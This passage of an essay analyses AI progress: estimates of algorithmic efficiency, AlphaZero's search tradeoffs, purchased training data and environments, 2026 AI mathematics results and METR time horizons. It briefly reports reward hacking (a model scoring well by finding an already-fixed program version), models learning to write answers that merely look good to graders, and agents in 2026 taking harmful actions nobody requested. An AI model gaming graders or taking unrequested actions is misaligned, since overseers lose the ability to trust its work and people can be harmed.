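Here a and b measure how quickly methods improve. The researchers chose the values of a and b that best explained why newer models made fewer errors than older models of the same size. They found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. Halving every 8 months is nearly a threefold gain in efficiency each year.

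From 2014 to 2023, this rate implies a 22,000-fold gain, but no comparison in their data showed a saving of even 10,000-fold. The researchers also estimated that 60 to 95 per cent of the reduction in error came from larger models and more training text, both of which need more compute, and 5 to 40 per cent from better algorithms.

Their data ended before developers began training models extensively to reason, and measured only how well models predicted text. In 2025 Ho, Denain and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Since not every model had taken every test, they first estimated each test's difficulty and put all the models on one scale of capability. They then used a simple equation:

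capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The number k shows how much capability a model gains from more compute, while b represents the quality of its methods and data. To estimate k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, each trained with much the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Across the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain in efficiency was:

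e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimates ranged from 1 to 50, mainly because the three Llama generations gave different values of k. The original Llama and Llama 2 implied yearly gains of about fivefold and fourfold, but Llama 3.1 implied twentyfold. When k is small, compute seems to have contributed little, which leaves more of the improvement to be explained by methods and data. The result therefore depends largely on twelve models, four from each generation.

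The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of the dangers of superhuman AI, got a still higher figure. Its paper *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the least compute any model had used to reach each level on a set of tests between 2023 and 2025. That minimum fell 16-fold a year at the median level and 60-fold on a weighted average. The paper's forecast for the next year was about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate would lie between 2-fold and 200-fold.

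This measures how little compute a developer needs to match a result that somebody has already achieved. Matching a result can be much easier than achieving it first, because a small model can learn from a larger model's answers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. The 3 per cent doesn't include the compute already spent on BERT. A commenter under the full version of *Catch-up algorithmic progress* also thought the estimate was too high. Newer models are more likely to have trained on material resembling the tests, and many use more inference compute for each answer.

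Epoch AI reviewed the published estimates and found that their uncertainty ranges ran from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The review gave a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the rate was between twofold and 50-fold. The rate is hard to estimate partly because leading companies often do not publish how much compute they used, particularly for training after the initial run on text. The statistical models can also mistake a difference between companies for progress over time. Parker Whitfill, one of the critics Epoch AI cites, argued that correcting for this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower than the 2024 estimate.

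### Dividing the credit

Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows threefold. Because effective compute is the product of the two, forecasters usually divide the credit by taking logarithms:

compute's share = log 5 ÷ (log 5 + log 3) ≈ 59 per cent

If efficiency instead grows sixfold, compute's share falls to 47 per cent. The table holds compute growth at fivefold and changes only the estimate of efficiency growth. The rate in its first row comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which reconstructed the gain from experiments on individual methods.

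| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 68% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | about 3× | 59% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 47% |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 41% |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 37% |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 28% |

The estimates cover different periods and kinds of training, so the table shows only how much the split depends on which estimate is used. The assumed growth rate of compute affects the split less. Gundlach and colleagues use 4.1-fold a year for notable models, which lowers the 59 per cent to 56.

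On these figures, compute might account for most of past progress or less than a third of it. Forecasts sometimes use a single convenient number, which hides this uncertainty. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent progress came from compute and half from software. This is a reasonable rough assumption, but the evidence does not establish it.

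### What the efficiency figure includes

Changes in model design also seem too small to explain a tenfold gain in efficiency every year. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. At a tenfold gain per year, DeepSeek-V3 should use compute about a million times as efficiently, yet both models are transformers and many of their basic methods are similar.

Better data may explain much of the difference. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* summarises an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for all the progress that compute does not explain. Developers once trained models on barely filtered web pages. They now select useful text, generate more of it with other models and pay companies to produce examples for particular tasks.

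Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, changed data and model recipes separately to compare their effects. They compared GPT-2's methods with those of the later model OLMo-2, and compared a 2019 collection of web pages with large, carefully filtered collections from 2025. Data accounted for more of the improvement than the model recipe. But they warned that it would be naive to conclude that work on models had mattered much less.

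If data explains much of the gain, the usual split between compute and algorithms leaves out the role of knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum could count better-chosen training text as evidence that systems improve by acquiring more useful knowledge. Compute also contributes to better training text, because using a model to filter or write it takes compute that estimates of the final training run may omit.

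### Methods that need more compute

The split has a deeper problem if some methods help only when a model uses a lot of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares two simple formulas, where A is the quality of the methods and T is the training compute:

ability = A × T

ability = min(A, T) × T

In the first formula, doubling A always doubles ability. In the second, better methods help only while there is enough compute to use them. Suppose A and T both start at 10, so ability is 100, and both later rise to 20, so ability is 400.

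If compute rises first, ability doubles from 100 to 200, and better methods then double it again to 400. On a logarithmic scale, each deserves half the credit. If methods improve first, ability stays at 100, and the extra compute then raises it to 400. Compute then seems to deserve all the credit, although the starting point and the result are the same. Averaging the two answers gives compute 75 per cent, but that is a convention for sharing credit and does not show how much each cause contributed by itself.

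Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that language models behave somewhat like this. They trained small transformers and removed recent improvements to measure how much each had contributed to efficiency. Most raised efficiency less than twofold. Together with the change from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers, these improvements raised it less than tenfold. Adding published estimates for methods they had not tested still gave a total gain of less than a hundredfold at small scale.

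They then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower error. When they extended these trends to the compute used in 2023, all the improvements they considered gave a total gain of 3,360-fold. Two changes produced 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale: replacing LSTMs with transformers, and dividing compute better between larger models and more training text.

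The measured gain could keep growing without either change happening again. In a hypothetical series of transformers, each model uses a mixture of experts, meaning that only part of the network processes each word. These models need about half the compute of ordinary transformers at every size, so their advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant. Their advantage over LSTMs, however, grows by 63 per cent a year as developers train larger models. A forecaster using the LSTM comparison would therefore report rapid algorithmic progress even if researchers had stopped inventing new methods.

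Chess offers a smaller example, in which the better method may depend on the computer. Programs that use neural networks can outperform older kinds on modern computers. But Hippke found that one such program, Leela Chess Zero, needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach roughly 3,000 Elo on a slow Pentium.

The results for language models depend on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the largest LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the conclusions extend to at least 10²² FLOP. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers and might get better results from LSTMs if they worked as hard on them. If the gap between the two architectures stops widening at larger sizes, the estimated gain will be much too high.

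There is also evidence of progress without more training compute. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much newer OpenAI model trained with about the same amount of compute. The newer model did substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. This improvement implies that efficiency grew by a factor of two to five each year. Better methods and data can improve a model at a fixed level of compute. But both models used an enormous amount of compute by the standards of 2012, so the comparison does not show that the same improvements would help a very small model.

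### The compute spent on finding better methods

Researchers also use compute to find better methods. They test a new design by training a model with it and comparing the result with the old design's. Many ideas fail, and the successful ones need further runs to find good settings. If an estimate counts only the final model's training, all the savings are attributed to the method, even when finding it took a great deal of compute.

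Small experiments can be misleading when a method's advantage grows with scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* estimates that the transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale, while some other improvements do little for small models or even make them worse. Researchers with little compute might reject such a method before discovering its value. A shortage of compute can therefore slow algorithmic progress, but it could also speed it up by encouraging researchers to look for methods that need less compute.

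It is hard to say what would have happened without faster computers, because removing the extra compute would also have removed some of the methods that people discovered with it. If compute stopped growing, further software progress would depend on how many of the remaining improvements researchers could find and use with the machines they had, which the historical split between compute and software doesn't measure.

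### A direct test

A laboratory could replace much of this extrapolation by training old and new models at the same levels of compute. It would combine methods from, say, 2014, 2019 and 2026 with training data from the same years, and train each combination at several sizes. It would need to tune every combination carefully and test the models on questions that were not in any of the training data. It would also need to hold inference compute constant, so that a newer model could not score higher merely by using more compute on each answer.

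It would make sense to measure the contribution of new methods separately from that of compute if the methods saved the same factor of compute at every scale. If the saving grew with scale, most of the gain would come from the combination of methods and compute. Keeping the methods fixed while changing the training data would show how much of the improvement came from better data.

One training run at the 2023 compute level used by Gundlach and colleagues would take 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, or a week on about 68 A100 chips at their rated speed. Real runs would take longer, especially for an LSTM, which has to process text in order. Tuning many combinations would require many more runs, but a large AI company could afford them. Tests at today's largest scales would cost far more, and companies have little commercial reason to train obsolete models on their best computers.

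The laboratory should also report all the compute used to find each method and prepare its data, including compute used for failed experiments and for generating text with other models. Researchers could then compare how much compute a method saves with how much it took to discover. Without those records, even a perfect comparison of finished models would leave out part of compute's contribution.

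## Whether compute can replace knowledge supplied by people

If better training data explains much of recent progress, it matters who supplies the knowledge in that data. Modern AI systems know a great deal and learned it with enormous amounts of compute, so both Lenat and Feigenbaum's side and Sutton's can claim them as a success. The remaining dispute is over how much of the knowledge has to come from people. One program learned chess from the rules alone, which suggests that people need to supply very little, but language models began with a large share of everything people have published, which suggests that people need to supply a great deal.

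### AlphaZero

DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero is the clearest case of compute replacing human knowledge. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learns. A neural network looks at a position, gives each possible move a probability, and estimates who will win. The program uses these numbers to decide which continuations to search, and the search usually finds a better move than the network would have picked alone. After playing against itself, the program adjusts the network so that its probabilities more closely match the search's choices and its estimates more closely match the results of the games. The improved network makes the next searches more effective, and the cycle repeats.

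AlphaZero started with random moves and overtook Stockfish 8 after four hours of training. Stockfish 8 relied on rules that experts had refined over decades, including rules about pawn structure and king safety.

| Chess | AlphaZero | Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of knowledge | 44 million games against itself | Rules written and tuned by people |
| Training hardware | 5,000 TPUs to play the games, 64 to train the network | No comparable training run |
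| Training time | 9 hours | No comparable training run |
| Hardware in the match | 4 TPUs | 64 processor threads |
| Positions searched per second | 80,000 | 70 million |

AlphaZero played its training games in nine hours on 5,000 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. A single TPU would have needed about five years, and a person playing ten games a day would need 12,000 years. In a match of 100 games at a minute a move, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72.

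AlphaZero searched one position for every 875 that Stockfish searched, so what it had learned replaced most of the search. This reduced compute by a much smaller factor, because running a large network on a position takes far more arithmetic than applying Stockfish's rules.

People still gave AlphaZero the rules of chess, a network laid out to match the board, the typical number of legal moves, and a limit on the length of a game. The rules let the program work out the exact result of any move and score every finished game without human help. Turing had worried that rewards and punishments carry too little information to teach a machine quickly. AlphaZero made up for this by playing millions of games on fast hardware and using search for extra guidance at every move.

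According to *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist had found rules of thumb that worked well for Go, so programs had to learn the game, first from records of human games and later from self-play. This counts against Lenat and Feigenbaum's view that people must supply the first stock of knowledge, at least where a program can practise without limit and always receives the result of each game.

### The exchange rate between training and search

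Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that knowledge reduces the need for search, and Dendral showed how much a chemist's rules could reduce it. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured the tradeoff between search and the knowledge a program acquires through training. He used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and try to connect opposite sides of the board. He trained them on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, then varied how many positions each could search before moving.

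On the largest board, ten times as much training compute let a program play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. Since 15 is 10 to the power of 1.18, the trade is roughly:

compute per move ∝ 1 ÷ (training compute)^1.18

A program is trained once but searches at every move. Suppose that training uses an amount of compute T and that all the games the program will ever play would use G. Ten times the training compute reduces the compute needed for play by a factor of 15, so the total changes from T + G to 10T + G/15. The new total is smaller if G is more than about 9.6T, or roughly ten times the original training compute. No further search can be saved once the program plays the network's suggested move without searching ahead.

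Jones was surprised that search could replace training so easily. His explanation was that search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the program's play in every position that might come up.

His results support Lenat and Feigenbaum's argument that knowledge can replace search, since learned knowledge did so at a steady rate. But they also hoped that knowledge would slow the exponential growth of the work as problems get larger, and his results support this less well. In Hex, the training compute needed for perfect play rose sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column. If that continued, a board five rows larger would take about 17,000 times as much. However, a program doesn't need to play perfectly to beat every human.

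The exchange rate may not hold outside small board games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that AlphaZero's method also improves predictably with compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but those are small board games too, with the fixed rules and definite winner that most work lacks.

### How much human text is left

Language models could not start from rules alone, because no set of rules determines whether a paragraph is true or useful. They learn first from text that people wrote, which developers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). Meta reported training Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025. A person reading eight hours a day would take about 600,000 years to read Qwen3's training text. The companies with the strongest models of 2026 generally keep the size of their training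 sets secret.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues forecast in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) that, between 2026 and 2032, training sets would become as large as the whole stock of public human text. They expected this to happen slightly earlier if developers train models on more text than is efficient in order to get better performance from a small model, which is cheaper to use. Epoch AI has put the usable stock at around 300 trillion tokens, a size that Qwen3's training set would reach after about three doublings.

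Running out of new public text would not necessarily stop progress. Villalobos and colleagues suggested that developers could generate text with models, apply what a model learns in fields with plenty of data to other fields, or find ways for models to learn more from each page. But more public text would not fill every gap, because people publish finished accounts and legal contracts far more often than records of how they produced them, including the mistakes they noticed along the way.

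### What laboratories buy besides chips

AI companies now pay people to fill those gaps. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes Alice Chiao, a doctor who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She asks a model questions based on her own cases and grades its answers against criteria that she and other doctors agreed on. The model's developers use the grades to train it. A PitchBook analyst estimated that this industry was worth at least $17 billion.

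Companies also buy recordings of people at work. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports asking prices in China of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for one record of what a user did in an application. A record of a complete piece of work can cost about $1,500. Some buyers have started checking whether such data improves their models, and have blacklisted suppliers of messy data.

The newest product is the reinforcement-learning environment, a simulated workplace for training models. Barber and Denain describe these environments for Epoch AI, drawing on interviews and messages from 18 people in the business. An environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, and a task might be making a table of revenue by region. The model attempts the task many times, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely.

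| Purchase | Reported price or spending |
|---|---|
| One task with a grader | usually $200 to $2,000 |
| Copy of a simple website | about $20,000 |
| Good copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Anthropic's environments for a year, as discussed in 2025 | over $1 billion |
| Six largest Chinese laboratories' yearly spending with US data firms | about $500 million |

The last figure covers all kinds of data work and comes from Forbes, as cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). Mercor, which employs Chiao, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 per cent of it from companies that build large AI models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its experts.

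These sums are small beside the cost of computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026. But a bakery also spends far less on yeast than on flour, and cannot make up for a lack of yeast by buying more flour. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* makes this argument with an estimate for a single task. If a model makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, and a million tokens cost $15, then:

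64 × 0.5 million tokens × $15 per million = $480

If the developers use the task in five training runs, they spend $2,400 on compute, so it would be foolish to use a badly made task to save a few hundred dollars. Mechanize sells such tasks and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the arithmetic is reasonable.

The environments are an attempt to give office work the automatic checking that chess already had. The rules of chess determine the result of every game, but somebody has to write a new grader for each kind of spreadsheet task. People supply less of the answer and more of the means of checking it, much as Brooks argued that learning moves human ingenuity elsewhere. They also have to check the graders, because a model can get a high score without doing the work, for instance by finding a later version of a program in which somebody has already fixed the bug. People in the business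 call this reward hacking, and most of those interviewed treated preventing it as the main test of quality.

Practice also works only if the model already knows enough to succeed occasionally. If it succeeds 2 per cent of the time, 64 attempts have a 73 per cent chance of including at least one success. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is under 1 per cent, and training has almost nothing to reinforce. Starting from random behaviour, as AlphaZero did, would therefore not work for a task such as filing an expense report. This fits Lenat and Feigenbaum's claim that a program needs to know a lot before it can learn quickly.

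### Whether the skills transfer

Graded practice would replace far more human knowledge if a model could learn in a few environments and then do well in others. There is little public evidence on how well skills transfer from simulated workplaces to real ones. The founder of a company that builds these environments told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but do less to improve a model's other abilities.

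*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) tested more than 20 models that had extra training in reasoning. Most of those that improved at mathematics did not carry the gains over to other fields. Huan and colleagues then trained copies of one model on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning generally preserved or improved the model's other abilities, while training it to imitate worked solutions often damaged them. The training method therefore affects transfer, but these tests all used set questions, so they did not measure the ability to decide which question to answer, which a job also requires.

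Companies pay $300,000 for a copy of Slack to train models on, which suggests that they don't expect practice at programming alone to make models good at all office work, although they may simply want faster progress in profitable fields.

### Extracting knowledge or generating it

One interpretation of these systems is that compute extracts knowledge people already had. A language model would then be a very good way of finding and combining what is in its training text, and practice would teach it to use that material more reliably. The other interpretation is that compute now generates knowledge wherever a machine can check the answers. AlphaZero generated knowledge of chess this way, but that does not show that language models do the same.

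Yue and colleagues found evidence for the first reading in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), which compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given a few hundred. Training had mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already find given enough attempts. Researchers at Nvidia trained a model for much longer in *ProRL* (2025) and reported that it could solve some tasks on which the original model failed every attempt. The first result may therefore reflect short training runs rather than a permanent limit.

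High test scores cannot show which reading is correct. The people who wrote even the research-level mathematics problems in FrontierMath Tier 4 already knew the answers. Problems that nobody had solved are a better test, because their solutions cannot have been in the training text.

### The mathematics of 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth flow can break down and reach infinite speed under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wanted to know whether this could happen. IBTimes' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 copies of an unreleased model worked on the problem and produced roughly 130 billion tokens. Their combined running time equals a century of continuous work by one copy. At Mechanize's price of $15 per million tokens, the run would cost about $2 million,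 though nobody outside OpenAI knows the real figure.

Another model then translated the result into Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof, much as the rules of chess determine whether a move is legal. But people still have to confirm that the code proves the right statement and matches the written argument. In October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code did not correspond to its paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thought the code did contain a solution, and OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs.

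The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, has been checked more thoroughly. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean code that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written programs had checked the proof.

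| Claim | Announced in 2026 | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes breakdown, OpenAI | 8 September | Mathematicians think it correct; paper and Lean code do not match |
| Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, OpenAI | 26 October | Output released for experts to study |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, OpenAI | 26 October | Output released for experts to study |
| Yang–Mills theory exists, OpenAI | 26 October | 1,147-page proof withheld while a committee reviews it |
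| Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge and Claude | 20 November | Lean and Mathlib communities have certified it |
| Navier–Stokes breakdown with no outside force, Alpöge and Buckmaster | 20 November | Nobody outside the team had checked it by 22 November |

Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* is the source for the status of the last claim. In early December the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for the Riemann hypothesis, according to IBTimes' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

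Human knowledge went into these results at several points. OpenAI started on Navier–Stokes after hearing rumours that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the mathematician Martin Hairer said that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next great problem to be solved. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis himself, but he wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me" (Hindustan Times, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster*) and that he was not yet expert in the parts it had worked out.

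The certified proof of the Riemann hypothesis is hard to explain if compute only extracts what people already knew, because nobody had proved it before. Human mathematicians also build on other people's papers, and they still get credit for new theorems. In mathematics, compute combined with a large stock of human knowledge has produced new knowledge. This doesn't show that a model could have started from axioms alone, as AlphaZero started from the rules of chess.

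Lenat and Feigenbaum might have found the sequence familiar, since they expected a machine to read first and do its own research later. Their hand-coding also has a counterpart in Mathlib, the library of formal mathematics that people built over years and that Alpöge's proof depends on.

### Where no checker exists

Lean can verify a proof without making it useful to anyone. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Lean also does not determine which theorems are worth proving. People chose these problems because generations of mathematicians had found them important.

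Outside mathematics, the checks are weaker. A program can pass all its tests and still have a design that makes it hard to change later, as a researcher told Barber and Denain. No mechanical test shows whether a diagnosis was wise, a contract fair or a business plan sound. Sometimes the outcome shows this, but a patient may take months to recover and a company can try its plan only once, whereas AlphaZero got 44 million game results in nine hours.

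Expert graders are a partial substitute. A grader can recognise a better answer than she would have written, and Chiao told Gold that the model sometimes gave answers she would not have thought of. Training a model on a grader's judgements could therefore take it somewhat beyond her knowledge. It could also teach the model to write answers that merely look good to doctors. A rubric also cannot reveal an error that all its authors share.

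Researchers could measure how far compute can replace people by repeating Jones's experiment with knowledge as one of the quantities varied. They would train several models with the same method, leaving different amounts of expert-written material and graded tasks out of each model's training, and measure how much extra compute restores the lost performance. They would need to test the models on real work in organisations whose software and tasks were not used in training. If a modest amount of compute made up the loss in medicine or management as well as in mathematics, people would matter much less as a source of knowledge. If no affordable amount of compute did, progress in those fields would depend on how quickly experts can write, grade and check.

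## Whether more compute has produced competent goal-directed action

Most jobs require deciding what to do next and changing the plan when a step fails. Critics of the argument from compute predicted that faster machines alone would not become good at this. Researchers have been testing that prediction since 2023, and scores on most of their tests have risen quickly. But the AI systems they test do much worse at ordinary work than at well-defined test problems.

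### Time horizons

The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

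METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Researchers pay professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and average the times of those who succeed. They then place a model in a harness that gives it tools, and run it six times on each task. Finally they fit a curve that relates success to human time, which can be written as:

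p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the model runs. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

METR (2026) put the horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. Three years later, it put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Horizons had grown at least 270-fold, doubling about eight times, or about once every four and a half months.

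Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading model at the time had managed five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 in February. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative.

The longest estimated time horizons are the least certain. METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because few of them are long enough. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a range of 2.7 to 10.4 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

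The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, for AI, difficulty hardly increases between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Raising an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's successors made the first part of their rise easily, but to get from 30 minutes to 16 hours they still had to improve about thirtyfold over a range where longer tasks are harder for AI.

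### Success half the time

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praised the care METR took with its tasks but thought the graph rested on a flawed premise. He objected to measuring difficulty by human working time, and to scoring a system by the tasks it gets right only half the time, a failure rate few people would accept in a household appliance.

The curve shows how much the required success rate matters. Solving it for t gives:

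t = h × ((1 − p) ÷ p)^(1/β)

Mythos Preview's 80 per cent horizon was about 4 hours, a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon, which makes β about 1. On the same curve, it would succeed 99 per cent of the time only at tasks that take a person about ten minutes or less. The ten-minute figure is an extrapolation, and METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons because measuring them would take many more short tasks.

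METR replies that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher reliability to grow in the same way. If the 99 per cent horizon also doubled every four and a half months, it would go from ten minutes to 16 hours in about two and a half years, and the problem Marcus identified would delay progress rather than prevent it.

Failures are also less random than the phrase "half the time" suggests. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at a third of the tasks near its horizon of roughly two hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who knew which tasks were in the first third could rely on GPT-5 for those.

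Evidence from ordinary work supports Marcus better. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents completed research tasks for its staff without help. The first two rows below are OpenAI's figures. The other two come from fitting METR's curve to those figures, assuming typical task lengths of 3 and 6 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success at tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
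| Success at tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50 per cent horizon | 54 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| Implied 80 per cent horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

On this calculation, the length of task that agents complete half the time grew more than two and a half times in seven months, while the length they complete reliably hardly changed. The last row is a rough estimate, because 80 per cent is far above any success rate in the data. But the writer Ramez Naam reached a similar figure in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He put the 80 per cent horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and at about nine minutes at Google.

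OpenAI cautioned that part of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers chose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). Such changes could also hide improvement if researchers delegate harder tasks as the agents get better.

Naam calculates that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one he found at OpenAI. Part of this gap arises because METR times professionals who are as unfamiliar with the project as a new employee would be. Naam reports estimates that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. If so, the messiness of real work would have to account for the remaining factor of about three.

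### Work that needs a judge

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists ways, acknowledged by METR, in which its tasks are less messy than real work: a computer can score every task, nobody else is involved, resources are seldom limited, and a single mistake is seldom heavily penalized. He also thinks that METR timed too few people and that they were not a representative sample.

OSWorld 2.0 is closer to office work because the system has to operate a computer and its ordinary programs. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 72.6 per cent and took about 40 minutes a task, while its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes. Failures fell by a fifth and the time by almost half, so the newer model improved more in speed than in success rate. These are OpenAI's figures for its own products, and the times come from simulations of how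 quickly each model would respond.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on less tidy tasks. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animations, building plans and data reports. Half had taken a professional more than about 11 hours. Human reviewers compared each AI system's work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best system, Manus, produced acceptable work for 2.5 per cent of the projects, and GPT-5 did so for 1.7 per cent.

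Later models are much stronger, so these scores are a baseline and don't describe AI in late 2026. They are still useful for checking what a time horizon means outside software. With a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and a β of 1, GPT-5 should have completed about 17 per cent of 11-hour tasks. It completed about 1.7 per cent. The projects needed video, drawings and sound as well as code, and a client could reject a whole project because of one ugly or unusable file.

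Agents have also had mixed results on improvement tasks with no fixed answer. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment with the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which volunteers had cut the time needed to train a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement cost about $2,500 in human work, then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. METR estimated that people would have gained about 4 per cent for $10,000, but stressed that its figure for human costs was very uncertain.

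METR tested judgement more directly in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that required judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

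Designing a test requires deciding what is worth knowing. Such decisions are a large part of goal-directed action in most professions, and a model can be very good at carrying out a plan without being good at choosing one. OpenAI's data only partly fit this distinction. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25 per cent of those that involved writing software to run finished models. The second kind of work is ordinary engineering, so agents' failures are not limited to judging what is worth doing.

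In 2026 some agents also took harmful actions that nobody had requested, so an agent could pursue a goal persistently without understanding what people wanted.

### Games without instructions

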